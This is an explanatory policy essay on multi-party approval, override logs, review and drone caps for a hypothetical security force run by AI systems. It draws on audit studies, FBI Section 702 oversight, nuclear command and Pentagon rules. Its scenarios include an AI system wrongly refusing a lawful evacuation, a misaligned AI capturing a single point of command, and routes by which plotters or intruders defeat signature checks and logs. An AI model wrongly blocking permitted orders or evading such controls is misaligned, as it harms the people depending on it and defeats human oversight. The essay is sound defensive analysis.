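The email seems mainly to have stopped people from going back to a file they had already opened, perhaps that of a relative or a former partner. In the group without a warning, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as the first violation. The other 13 are too few to show whether a warning also protects other patients.

The trial measured snooping, not emergency overrides. A nurse who looks at a file may believe that nobody has noticed until she gets an email, but a commander who has sent drones into a crowd already knows that people noticed. The speed of the response is more relevant, because a reviewer who demands an explanation on the first night may get it before the commander uses the override again.

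### Audits of roads and town halls

Stronger evidence comes from a randomized experiment on public spending. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with government money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In some villages, chosen at random, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come.

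To find out how much money was missing, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated the quantity of sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. About 27.7% of the spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, and 19.2% in villages that were certain to have one. The size of the effect varied with the statistical method, but overall Olken estimates that certain audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points.

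Some of the villages had audits both during and after construction, but they did no better than those audited only afterwards. Expecting an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made.

Nearly 20% of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, not proof of theft. In the formula, q had risen to 1 while d stayed low. The penalty was also modest, since prosecutions were rare and the main threat was that the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting. Officials in audited villages gave more of the road jobs to their relatives, so some may have replaced theft with a favour that was harder to punish.

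Olken also tried asking the villagers to do the checking. Sending out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had little effect on the total amount missing. Paying someone to read the security force's log is likely to work better than publishing it and hoping that citizens will read it.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, studied a much larger programme. Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has picked municipalities for audit in public draws held alongside the national lottery. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors then spend one or two weeks examining how each municipality has used federal money. By February 2015 they had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

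Avis and colleagues found that corruption was about 8% lower in Brazilian municipalities that auditors had visited before than in those on their first audit. The proportional fall in Indonesia was larger, since eight percentage points there amounted to about 30%. One likely reason is that the Indonesian officials knew an audit was coming, while a Brazilian municipality with a past audit had the same chance as any other of being selected in the next draw.

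A past audit also raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%. In the study's statistical model, fear of such action explains 72% of the fall in corruption. Mayors also learned from audits of neighbouring municipalities. In places with local media, each additional neighbouring audit reduced corruption by 7.5%.

The lottery may be important to these results. Avis and colleagues contrast them with a study of Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate the audits. Audit reports released there just before an election reduced corruption only briefly. The security force's reviewer should also draw her samples in a way that nobody in the force can predict.

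The Brazilian audits did not reduce mismanagement. This makes sense because a threat of punishment can't stop mistakes people don't know they are making.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI is a closer parallel to a security force, because it is armed and has access to secret information. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. This also picks up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. The FBI may search its share of the material for an American's name or phone number, but only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. These searches are not emergency overrides and are far more common, but auditors have checked them for years.

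The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that from about 2016, Justice Department lawyers who audited samples of the FBI's searches found more and more violations. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Constitution. The FBI then required staff to give a reason for each search for an American, but let them choose it from a menu. The violations continued. In one batch, the FBI searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and in another it searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020.

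Many violations came from confusion about the standard, which the FBI and its auditors did not interpret in the same way. In 2021 and 2022, the FBI made four important changes:

- In June and August 2021, it changed its software so that a search no longer included Section 702 material unless the user selected it.
- From June 2021, a lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches.
- From autumn 2021, staff had to type a specific reason instead of choosing one from the menu.
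- From March 2022, the FBI's deputy director had to approve searches concerning politicians and journalists, among others.

In 2023 the FBI added escalating penalties for negligent searches. An April 2024 law required a lawyer or supervisor to approve nearly every search for an American in advance, and required the Justice Department to audit every one within 180 days.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, publishes yearly counts. The 2021 and 2022 figures are from *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia article that cites the official reports. The 2023 and 2024 figures are from AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025). The latest figure is from an FBI letter to Congress, reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

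| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.4 million |
| 2022 | about 204,000 (or 119,000) |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The lower figure for 2022 apparently counts repeated searches for the same term only once, as the later figures do.

Among searches that the Justice Department reviewed, the share that broke the standard also fell, from 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022. In the year after the 2024 law, the department reviewed 9,089 searches and found that 68 (0.7%) broke the standard. More than half of these were typing errors. Another 59 met the standard but broke a procedural rule, usually because nobody had approved them in advance. Later official figures are similar. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a compliance rate of 98.9%, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reports that a federal privacy board found 98.5%.

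All these rates cover only the searches on the auditors' list, which was incomplete. According to the Brennan Center, the Justice Department discovered in August 2024 that a filtering tool let FBI staff search for Americans without the system counting or tracking it. The tool narrowed existing results to particular people, and the FBI had not regarded this as a separate search. For a while, then, the department's audits of "every" search left out some it didn't know about. Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. The FBI now records use of the tool.

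The security force could have the same problem if its designers define an override too narrowly. For example, if an officer changes a patrol's destination after the AI systems have approved the patrol, the software might treat the change as an adjustment and leave it out of the log. A reviewer can look for such gaps by comparing the log with records that the force doesn't control, such as hospital admissions and complaints from the public.

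### Separating audits from other changes

The largest fall in searches probably came mostly from a change to the FBI's software default rather than from audits. Until then, the software automatically included Section 702 material, so staff often searched it without meaning to. The number of searches dropped by 94% in the year to November 2022, the first full year after the change. The surveillance court called the new default the "only apparent explanation" for the steep fall in the first three months.

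Prior approval seems to explain the fall in improper batches. Auditors traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batches between 2019 and 2021. After the FBI extended the approval rule to every batch in September 2023, they found only two improper batches. The number of batches also fell, from 51 in spring 2022 to five in spring 2025, so the rule may have worked partly by discouraging staff from running them.

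The effect of auditing every search is hard to isolate because the 2024 law introduced it together with prior approval for individual searches. Most of the improvement came before the law. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General credited oversight with promoting compliance but did not try to measure each reform's contribution. It also relied on the department's own judgments about which searches were improper, and warned that one good year did not prove the problem was over.

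Auditors had checked samples throughout the years when violations were increasing, so auditing alone evidently did not prevent them. But the auditors did identify what the FBI needed to change, including the confusing standard, the batches and the accidental searches. They later found that some staff had used workarounds to read results without typing a reason, and the FBI stopped this by requiring the reason before the search.

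A reviewer of the security force could show the designers which wrongful refusals cause the most overrides, even if she never caught a plotter.

### Proper uses that people avoid

A drop in searches can be a problem if staff are not running searches they should. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general that this might be happening, and that staff could miss a threat as a result. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the privacy board also raised this concern. Some officials described colleagues who feared "FISA jail", the suspension and retraining that can follow an improper search.

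The fear seems out of proportion to the risk. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI ruled on more than 800 cases of improper searches and found negligence in only six. However, some employees waited months for a decision, and a long investigation can feel like a punishment even if it finds no negligence. None of the employees interviewed said they were reluctant to search themselves, so the evidence that fear discourages searches is mostly second-hand.

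An override holder who worries about an investigation might hesitate while hostages are dying. The reviewer should clear proper uses quickly and publicly, as the FBI has begun to do with a faster procedure for typing errors. She should also examine a few emergencies in which the holder did not use the override, so that doing nothing isn't always safer for the holder's career.

### People who don't expect to answer for it

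The main objection to relying on review is that it deters only people who expect to remain accountable. This adds another term to the condition. If s is the chance that the reviewers and courts will still be able to punish the override holder afterwards, the condition becomes

q × d × s × L > G

For a doctor who reads a neighbour's file, s is close to 1. For someone who uses the security force to take over the state, s is roughly the chance that the attempt fails. If the plotter estimates that chance at 30%, the penalty must be more than three times as large as the gain to deter them, even if the reviewer is certain to examine the override and recognise the abuse. The gain is control of a country, and it is hard to think of a penalty three times as large.

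The audit studies fit this argument. Olken found that audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years. He estimated that missing spending fell to about 6% in those villages. In a simulation by Avis and colleagues, a 10% increase in the chance of an audit reduced corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors, who could run again, and by 9.3% among second-term mayors, who could not. Olken's result comes from a subgroup and the mayoral result from a model, so both are less certain than the studies' main findings.

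Review might still deter the people whose help a plotter needs. A technician or a junior officer gains much less from a coup than its leader does, and may be less confident that it will succeed. But a plotter with a force of drones needs far fewer helpers than one with an ordinary army, so review would provide less protection.

### Dismissing the reviewers

Officials can also reduce their chance of being punished by removing the people who would investigate them. American inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside government departments. The president can dismiss them, but must by law give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive, case-specific reason.

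On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, according to CBS News. They included the inspector general of the Department of Defense. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Congress had received no notice. The departments then cut off the inspectors' access to computers and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

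Eight of the inspectors sued in February. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that the president had violated the law, but she did not reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) explains that she did not consider the loss of 30 days' work an irreparable harm. If she had reinstated them, the president could also have given Congress proper notice and dismissed them again a month later. She then paused the case until the Supreme Court had decided another dispute about the president's power to dismiss officials. In July 2026, almost 18 months after the dismissals, she was still setting dates for the next stage.

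Congress did not restore them to their jobs either. Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin sent a letter about the dismissals, and a group of senators filed a brief in support of the lawsuit. Trump nominated replacements for four of the eight, and by June 2025 at least two of those nominations had advanced, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

A reviewer can also lose influence without anyone being dismissed. The FBI's internal audit office, created in 2020 after repeated violations, had more than a dozen vacancies throughout its existence. In March 2025 its staff learned that it would become part of another division and would no longer be led by an assistant director. Its head resigned the next month. The Justice Department's duty to audit every search was also temporary, and the 2024 law required it to end by 20 April 2026.

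The rule on notice would have delayed the dismissals by a month at most, and breaking it had no immediate consequence. A stronger rule would keep the security force's reviewer in office until a court or parliament approved her dismissal. The drones could help enforce this by rejecting a new override until the reviewer had signed for the complete records of the last one. An override holder who forced her out would then lose the override. Her signature should confirm only that she has the records, because a reviewer who could withhold it for other reasons could block the override in the next emergency.

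## Putting the limits together for an AI-run security force

None of the five tools is enough alone, so the hypothetical design below combines them all for the security force whose orders need the agreement of three AI systems. Its figures are illustrative and untested, and a real force would have to set its own through drills.

### One override from request to review

Suppose the force has 2,000 drones, and a commander wants to carry out an order that at least one of the AI systems has refused.

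| Time since request (h:min) | What happens | What the drones check |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The commander signs a request for that one order, with a written reason, the place, the units and an end time | The order covers one district and leaves out parliament, the courts, the approvers and the reviewer |
| By 0:10 | Three of five approvers sign | Three valid signatures on the exact order |
| By 0:11 | The log operator publishes a sealed entry, and a court's computer confirms that it holds a readable copy | Proof of publication and the witnesses' signatures |
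| 0:11 | The drones act | Their own clock and position |
| By 12:00 | Parliament ratifies the override, or it lapses | Signatures from 151 of 300 members |
| Afterwards | The reviewer receives all the records and reports within 14 days | Her receipt, before they accept another override |

As suggested earlier, the interior minister appoints two of the approvers, and the opposition, the judges and a human rights commission appoint one each. All five are human, and each has a deputy with a separate key who takes over if the approver doesn't answer within three minutes. Anyone who has signed can withdraw their signature, and the override ends if fewer than three signatures remain. Any of the five can also pause the override for 15 minutes.

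No more than 40 drones can act under overrides at any one time, and unratified overrides can total no more than 12 hours in any 30 days. Thirty one-hour overrides a year would use about two and a half of those hours a month. A ratified override can continue until the force reaches 72 hours of override time in any 90 days. If an attack keeps parliament from voting, a court named in the law can grant one 12-hour extension.

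### A real attack with two approvers out of reach

At 14:05, gunmen in stolen police uniforms open fire at a power station. One AI system mistakes them for real police and refuses the order to stop them. The commander signs an override request at 14:08, but the attackers are jamming the network, which cuts off two approvers and their deputies.

The approval threshold is the limit that matters here. All three remaining approvers have to agree, so a single mistaken refusal blocks the override. If each wrongly refuses 5% of genuine requests, the commander has an 86% chance of getting a genuine request approved, compared with 99.9% when all five approvers can answer. If the three all sign by 14:17, the drones act at 14:18.

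The drones therefore do not use force against the gunmen for 13 minutes. They can still film the gunmen, block the road and guide staff to safety if the AI systems approve those orders. If the jamming cut off a third approver, there would be no override, and people might die. A separate radio or satellite link to each approver would probably save more lives than requiring fewer approvals.

The other limits hardly matter that afternoon. If the fighting continues into the night, parliament has until 02:08 to ratify the override.

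### A faulty AI system blocks a lawful order

After a software update, one of the three systems misinterprets "clear the houses" as an order to attack them, so it refuses to let the drones evacuate a flooded district. The other two systems approve the evacuation.

The approvers see the reason the faulty system gave, phone the emergency call centre and sign within eight minutes. The evacuation starts about ten minutes late. Nothing harmful is approved, and the approval threshold helps mainly by making someone check that there is a flood.

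The harder problem comes later if nobody repairs the system, because the commander then needs an override every time the drones have to clear a building, and the approvers get used to signing. If about 500 orders are wrongly blocked for every abusive one attempted, as estimated earlier, an approver who signed everything unread would be right 99.8% of the time. A plotter could also cause the fault on purpose to hide one abusive request among many honest ones.

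Two limits discourage this. The reviewer reports the fault within 14 days, and the 12 hours allowed without ratification soon run out, after which the commander has to persuade parliament or fix the system. Engineers in a hurry might fix the system by making it approve nearly everything, so the repair needs the same signatures and tests as any other change to the AI systems.

### A leader seeks to seize power

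Suppose a prime minister expects to lose a confidence vote in the morning and wants the opposition's leaders in custody by dawn. If he orders the drones to surround parliament, they will refuse at once because no override covers that building. So he has the commander request a raid at 03:00 on a "terrorist cell" in the hotel where the leaders are staying.

The minister's two appointees sign. The prime minister now needs a signature from one of the other three approvers, and by the earlier arithmetic he has about a 14% chance of getting it. If all three refuse, the threshold isn't met and the raid never starts, but the log still records his attempt.

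If he does get a third signature, 40 drones go to the hotel. The sealed entry appears in the log a minute before they move, and the court holds a readable copy. An approver who recognises the address can pause the raid, and a judge can order the prisoners' release. But if everyone is asleep, the drones could have the opposition's leaders in custody within half an hour. Unless 151 members ratify the override, it lapses at 15:00 and any prisoners who are still alive are freed.

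The cap on drones may be the limit that stops a coup, because forty drones can take over a hotel but probably can't hold a capital. In Seoul, the soldiers' reluctance gave legislators time to vote. Drones would not provide that delay, so the design has to keep most of the force out of the plotter's control.

A patient leader is much more dangerous. Over several years he could fill the judges' and the commission's seats with allies, and his party might have a majority in parliament. Three friendly approvers would then sign, parliament would ratify, and only the cap on drones, the 72-hour total and the review would still limit him. He could also use ordinary soldiers instead of the drones. The design makes it harder for a few people to seize power suddenly, but it can't protect a country where the leader's allies already control most of the institutions.

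### An intruder with stolen credentials

An intruder who steals the commander's key can only send requests. The approvers phone the commander, who knows nothing about the request, and the attempt ends within minutes.

An intruder who also has two approvers' keys still needs a third signature. With three keys, the intruder meets the threshold and the drones will obey. The published log then provides the next check. When it shows that someone has used an approver's key, it triggers an alert on that approver's phone, which is separate from the signing device. If an approver sees the alert and pauses the override five minutes later, the intruder will already have controlled 40 drones for long enough to kill people. The pause lasts only 15 minutes, so the keys' real owners must withdraw their signatures within that time, which they can do from a second device.

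An intruder may have easier options than stealing keys. The thieves who robbed Bybit changed what the signers saw, without taking their keys. An intruder could also attack the server that sends software to the drones and remove the signature check. Approvers would then receive no request, nothing would appear in the log, and all the limits in the table would fail together.

### Three tests for any limit

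The four cases suggest three tests.

A limit has to take effect before the harm becomes irreversible. Publication, the threshold, the excluded places and the cap on drones take effect before the drones act, or at the same moment. Expiry, ratification and review come later. An override that allows lethal force should therefore face more limits at the start, such as a fourth signature, while an override to evacuate houses could rely more on the later ones.

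Nobody using the override must be able to change its limits, appoint its approvers or silence its reviewers. Programmers can easily enforce part of this by making the drones reject any override order that affects keys, clocks, software or the log. The rest needs a law that stops appointments and dismissals of approvers and reviewers from the start of an override until the review is finished. Otherwise, the minister could replace a stubborn approver at 03:05. A plotter could also use force, since 40 drones could detain two approvers as easily as they could empty a hotel. The ban on acting against approvers helps only if the drones can recognise them, which a plotter would try to prevent.

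Finally, the limits must not all depend on software that one administrator can alter. If five limits each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all five fail together 1 time in 100,000. A 1% chance that a plotter bribes or threatens an administrator who can switch them all off raises that risk to about 1 in 100, a thousand times as high.

Besides requiring approval for software updates, the designers could put the signature check on a separate chip that comes from another supplier and that the ordinary update system can't reach. Some limits need no software. If a drone's battery lasts two hours, a 12-hour override needs five recharges, and depots that answer to different institutions could refuse to provide them. People would have to control the chargers, and the depots would have to be far enough apart that 40 drones couldn't seize them all.

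### What nuclear command offers

Governments have dealt with a similar problem since they first built nuclear weapons, which give a few people control of overwhelming force. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) applies their experience to armies of AI systems.

Like the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, his starts from soldiers' ability to refuse orders. A general's order to take an island becomes thousands of smaller orders as it passes down the ranks. At each step, people can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful.

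Automation removes these people from the bottom up. In the "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones, which replace human wingmen who might have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives a goal, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and divides the work among a swarm. If this continues, one person could end up commanding a network that carries out every order. An outside hacker, an insider planning a coup or a misaligned AI system would then need to capture only that one point of control. Torges stresses that the danger grows well before this extreme, as fewer and fewer points control a decisive share of the force.

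He groups the nuclear safeguards into three types:

- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. In the worked design, the signatures provide this.
- Containment means that one captured point cannot turn the whole force. The cap of 40 drones does this, and so would the use of different software in different units.
- Soundness of command means that something checks the orders from the top, either because several parties must agree or because those below can refuse on narrow grounds such as legality. The three AI systems, the five approvers and parliament belong here.

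Nuclear command is strongest on integrity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) describes an American network that some estimate has more than 200 systems. The network must deliver the president's orders and prevent unauthorised or accidental launches. According to the Delegation Risk Framework's online analysis *Nuclear Launch Authority*, the two-person rule prevents any single member of a missile, submarine or bomber crew from launching a weapon. Electronic locks on the weapons add another barrier.

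The two-person rule does not apply to the president, however. Only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and the law requires nobody else to agree. The defense secretary passes on the order but can't veto it. The two officers in a launch centre guard against each other's misconduct and against forged orders, but they have no formal say in whether a genuine order is wise. Wellerstein (2020) found that the authority appears to rest with a single head of state in practically every nuclear-armed country.

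Sole authority is usually defended on grounds of speed. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that a president who wants to launch before incoming enemy missiles land may have only minutes, but that in other situations leaders may have days or weeks. Sole authority covers those slower situations too, even though requiring a second signature would do little harm in them. The security force should avoid the same mistake by setting separate rules for emergencies that last minutes and those that last days.

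### Why commanders resist one kind of safeguard

Torges expects armed forces to adopt integrity and containment willingly, because both protect the commander's control from hackers and faulty machines. Commanders often resist soundness because it limits them, and it usually can't be adopted without their agreement.

This seems right about integrity, but containment is less simple. A general will happily limit how many drones a captain can reach. A limit on the general's own reach, like the cap of 40 drones, is much closer to soundness, and the general has the same reason to oppose both. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the new American command is meant to fuse the military's drone operations. Whether that weakens containment depends on how many drones one person or system will be able to command, which would be a good question for Congress to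 ask before the command is fully established.

If the argument is correct, waiting for armed forces to propose a 3-of-5 rule for their own leaders is a poor plan. Someone outside the chain of command has to require it, preferably before the drones are deployed.

### The Pentagon's directive and its waiver

The United States already has a rule requiring several officials to agree, but it governs the approval of weapons rather than their use. The rule is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published edition of Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, the June order mentioned earlier, required an update by early September 2026, so a newer text may soon replace this edition, or may already have done so.

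The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development. Before the military fields it, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. Both stages use a 3-of-3 rule, but all the approvers work for the same defense secretary, who could sway them together.

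Some weapons need no such review, including systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects such as missiles rather than people.

The waiver for urgent military need is one sentence long. Any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for it, and the directive does not define urgent need, set an end date for the waiver or require anyone to check it later. The notice that Congress now requires does not end the waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole. It removes only the senior review, so the duties to test the weapon, examine its legality and design it for human judgment remain.

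The same government has set stricter rules for waivers in a less dangerous area. The June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), an exception can last no more than a year, and agencies must report it to two of the president's advisers. The directive sets no such limit on waivers for untested lethal drones.

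The directive also does badly on the second test. A Deputy Secretary of Defense approved the 2023 text, so the office that can waive the review can also rewrite the rules for waivers. The instructions for the update don't change this. They call for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which is mostly a demand for integrity. Following them may well produce drones that obey only genuine orders, but they don't require anyone to check the orders of the person at the top.

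### Writing shared approval into law

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) starts from the same weakness, noting that only a directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States and that the Pentagon could rescind it at any time. It suggests that Congress consider rules that would make these weapons harder to use against domestic opponents. Its ideas include approval by several parties, a limit on how much autonomous force one person can command, and geofencing, which stops a machine from operating outside a set area.

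The proposals also cover what happens afterwards. Agencies would have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour by AI systems to an outside body, such as a court or a congressional committee. National security whistleblowers could talk to Congress more easily, and Congress's auditors would get more capacity to examine military AI.

Congress could pass such rules as part of the defence bill it has to pass every year. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision that would keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In October, the Center for American Progress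 was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

One person acting alone can satisfy a rule that keeps a human in charge of lethal force, as when a prime minister personally orders drones to storm a hotel. Such a rule protects people from mistakes by machines, but only a rule that requires several people to approve the order protects them from the person who gives it.

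Forethought's ideas are also only a starting point, because they leave open how many people should approve, who should appoint them and what should happen in an emergency. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, since the Pentagon could not withdraw it alone, but presidents have got round the 60-day limit on war, which is also a statute. A law on autonomous weapons should therefore have the machines count the hours and check the signatures, and make it a crime to remove those checks.

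### The case for speed

Military officials have good reasons to dislike these limits. Drones and missiles arrive within minutes, and an enemy will attack the network that connects the approvers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that when Hegseth issued an order to speed up American defences against drones, a spokesperson for the task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy". Torges adds that competition can force a country to automate once its rivals have done so.

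*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in the war with Iran, American forces used Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If three AI systems had to agree on each target and wrongly blocked 5% of them, the five approvers would have received a request about every half hour, day and night. At the 5,000 targets a day that the programme says it has since reached, they would get one about every six minutes, which is too many for the worked design to handle.

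Yet a single human approver doesn't cope well at that pace either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that someone who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is rubber-stamping them. It contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rightly disbelieved a computer's warning of a nuclear attack, and who had only one alarm to consider and time to doubt it. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* mentions reports of targeting decisions that took as little as 20 seconds, in which the human did little more than confirm that the target was male. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

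Speed also creates risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that autonomy is valuable for fast decisions and where communications fail, but argues that these are also the conditions in which AI models are most fragile, operators trust them too readily and no human is there to step in. It calls for a law that sets a minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill.

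Part of the answer is to apply the strictest limits at home, because a coup needs force in the capital, not against missile launchers abroad. With geofencing, the same drone could follow wartime rules overseas but need three approvers' signatures inside its own country. This would not suit a country fighting an invasion on its own soil unless parliament relaxed the rule for the front line while keeping it for the capital.

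Another part is to decide in advance how to handle the cases that need the fastest response. The Pentagon's exemption for defending bases is a sensible model, because nobody can seize power by shooting down incoming missiles. The security force could have standing approval to intercept drones and missiles over its own bases, so it could act immediately without an emergency override.

For everything else, stopping can be easy while using force stays hard. The directive already has some rules that make stopping easier. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, and a weapon that can't finish an attack within the intended time and area must end it or ask the operator. In the worked design, one approver can pause an override that took three to start. A mistaken pause could still do harm, because it would give the gunmen at the power station another 15 minutes.

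Plotters could abuse the pause because it is easy to trigger, so it should affect only drones acting under the override. It should return them to the normal rules, under which they still carry out any order that all three AI systems approve. Grounding the whole fleet is a far bigger step and should need two people from different institutions.
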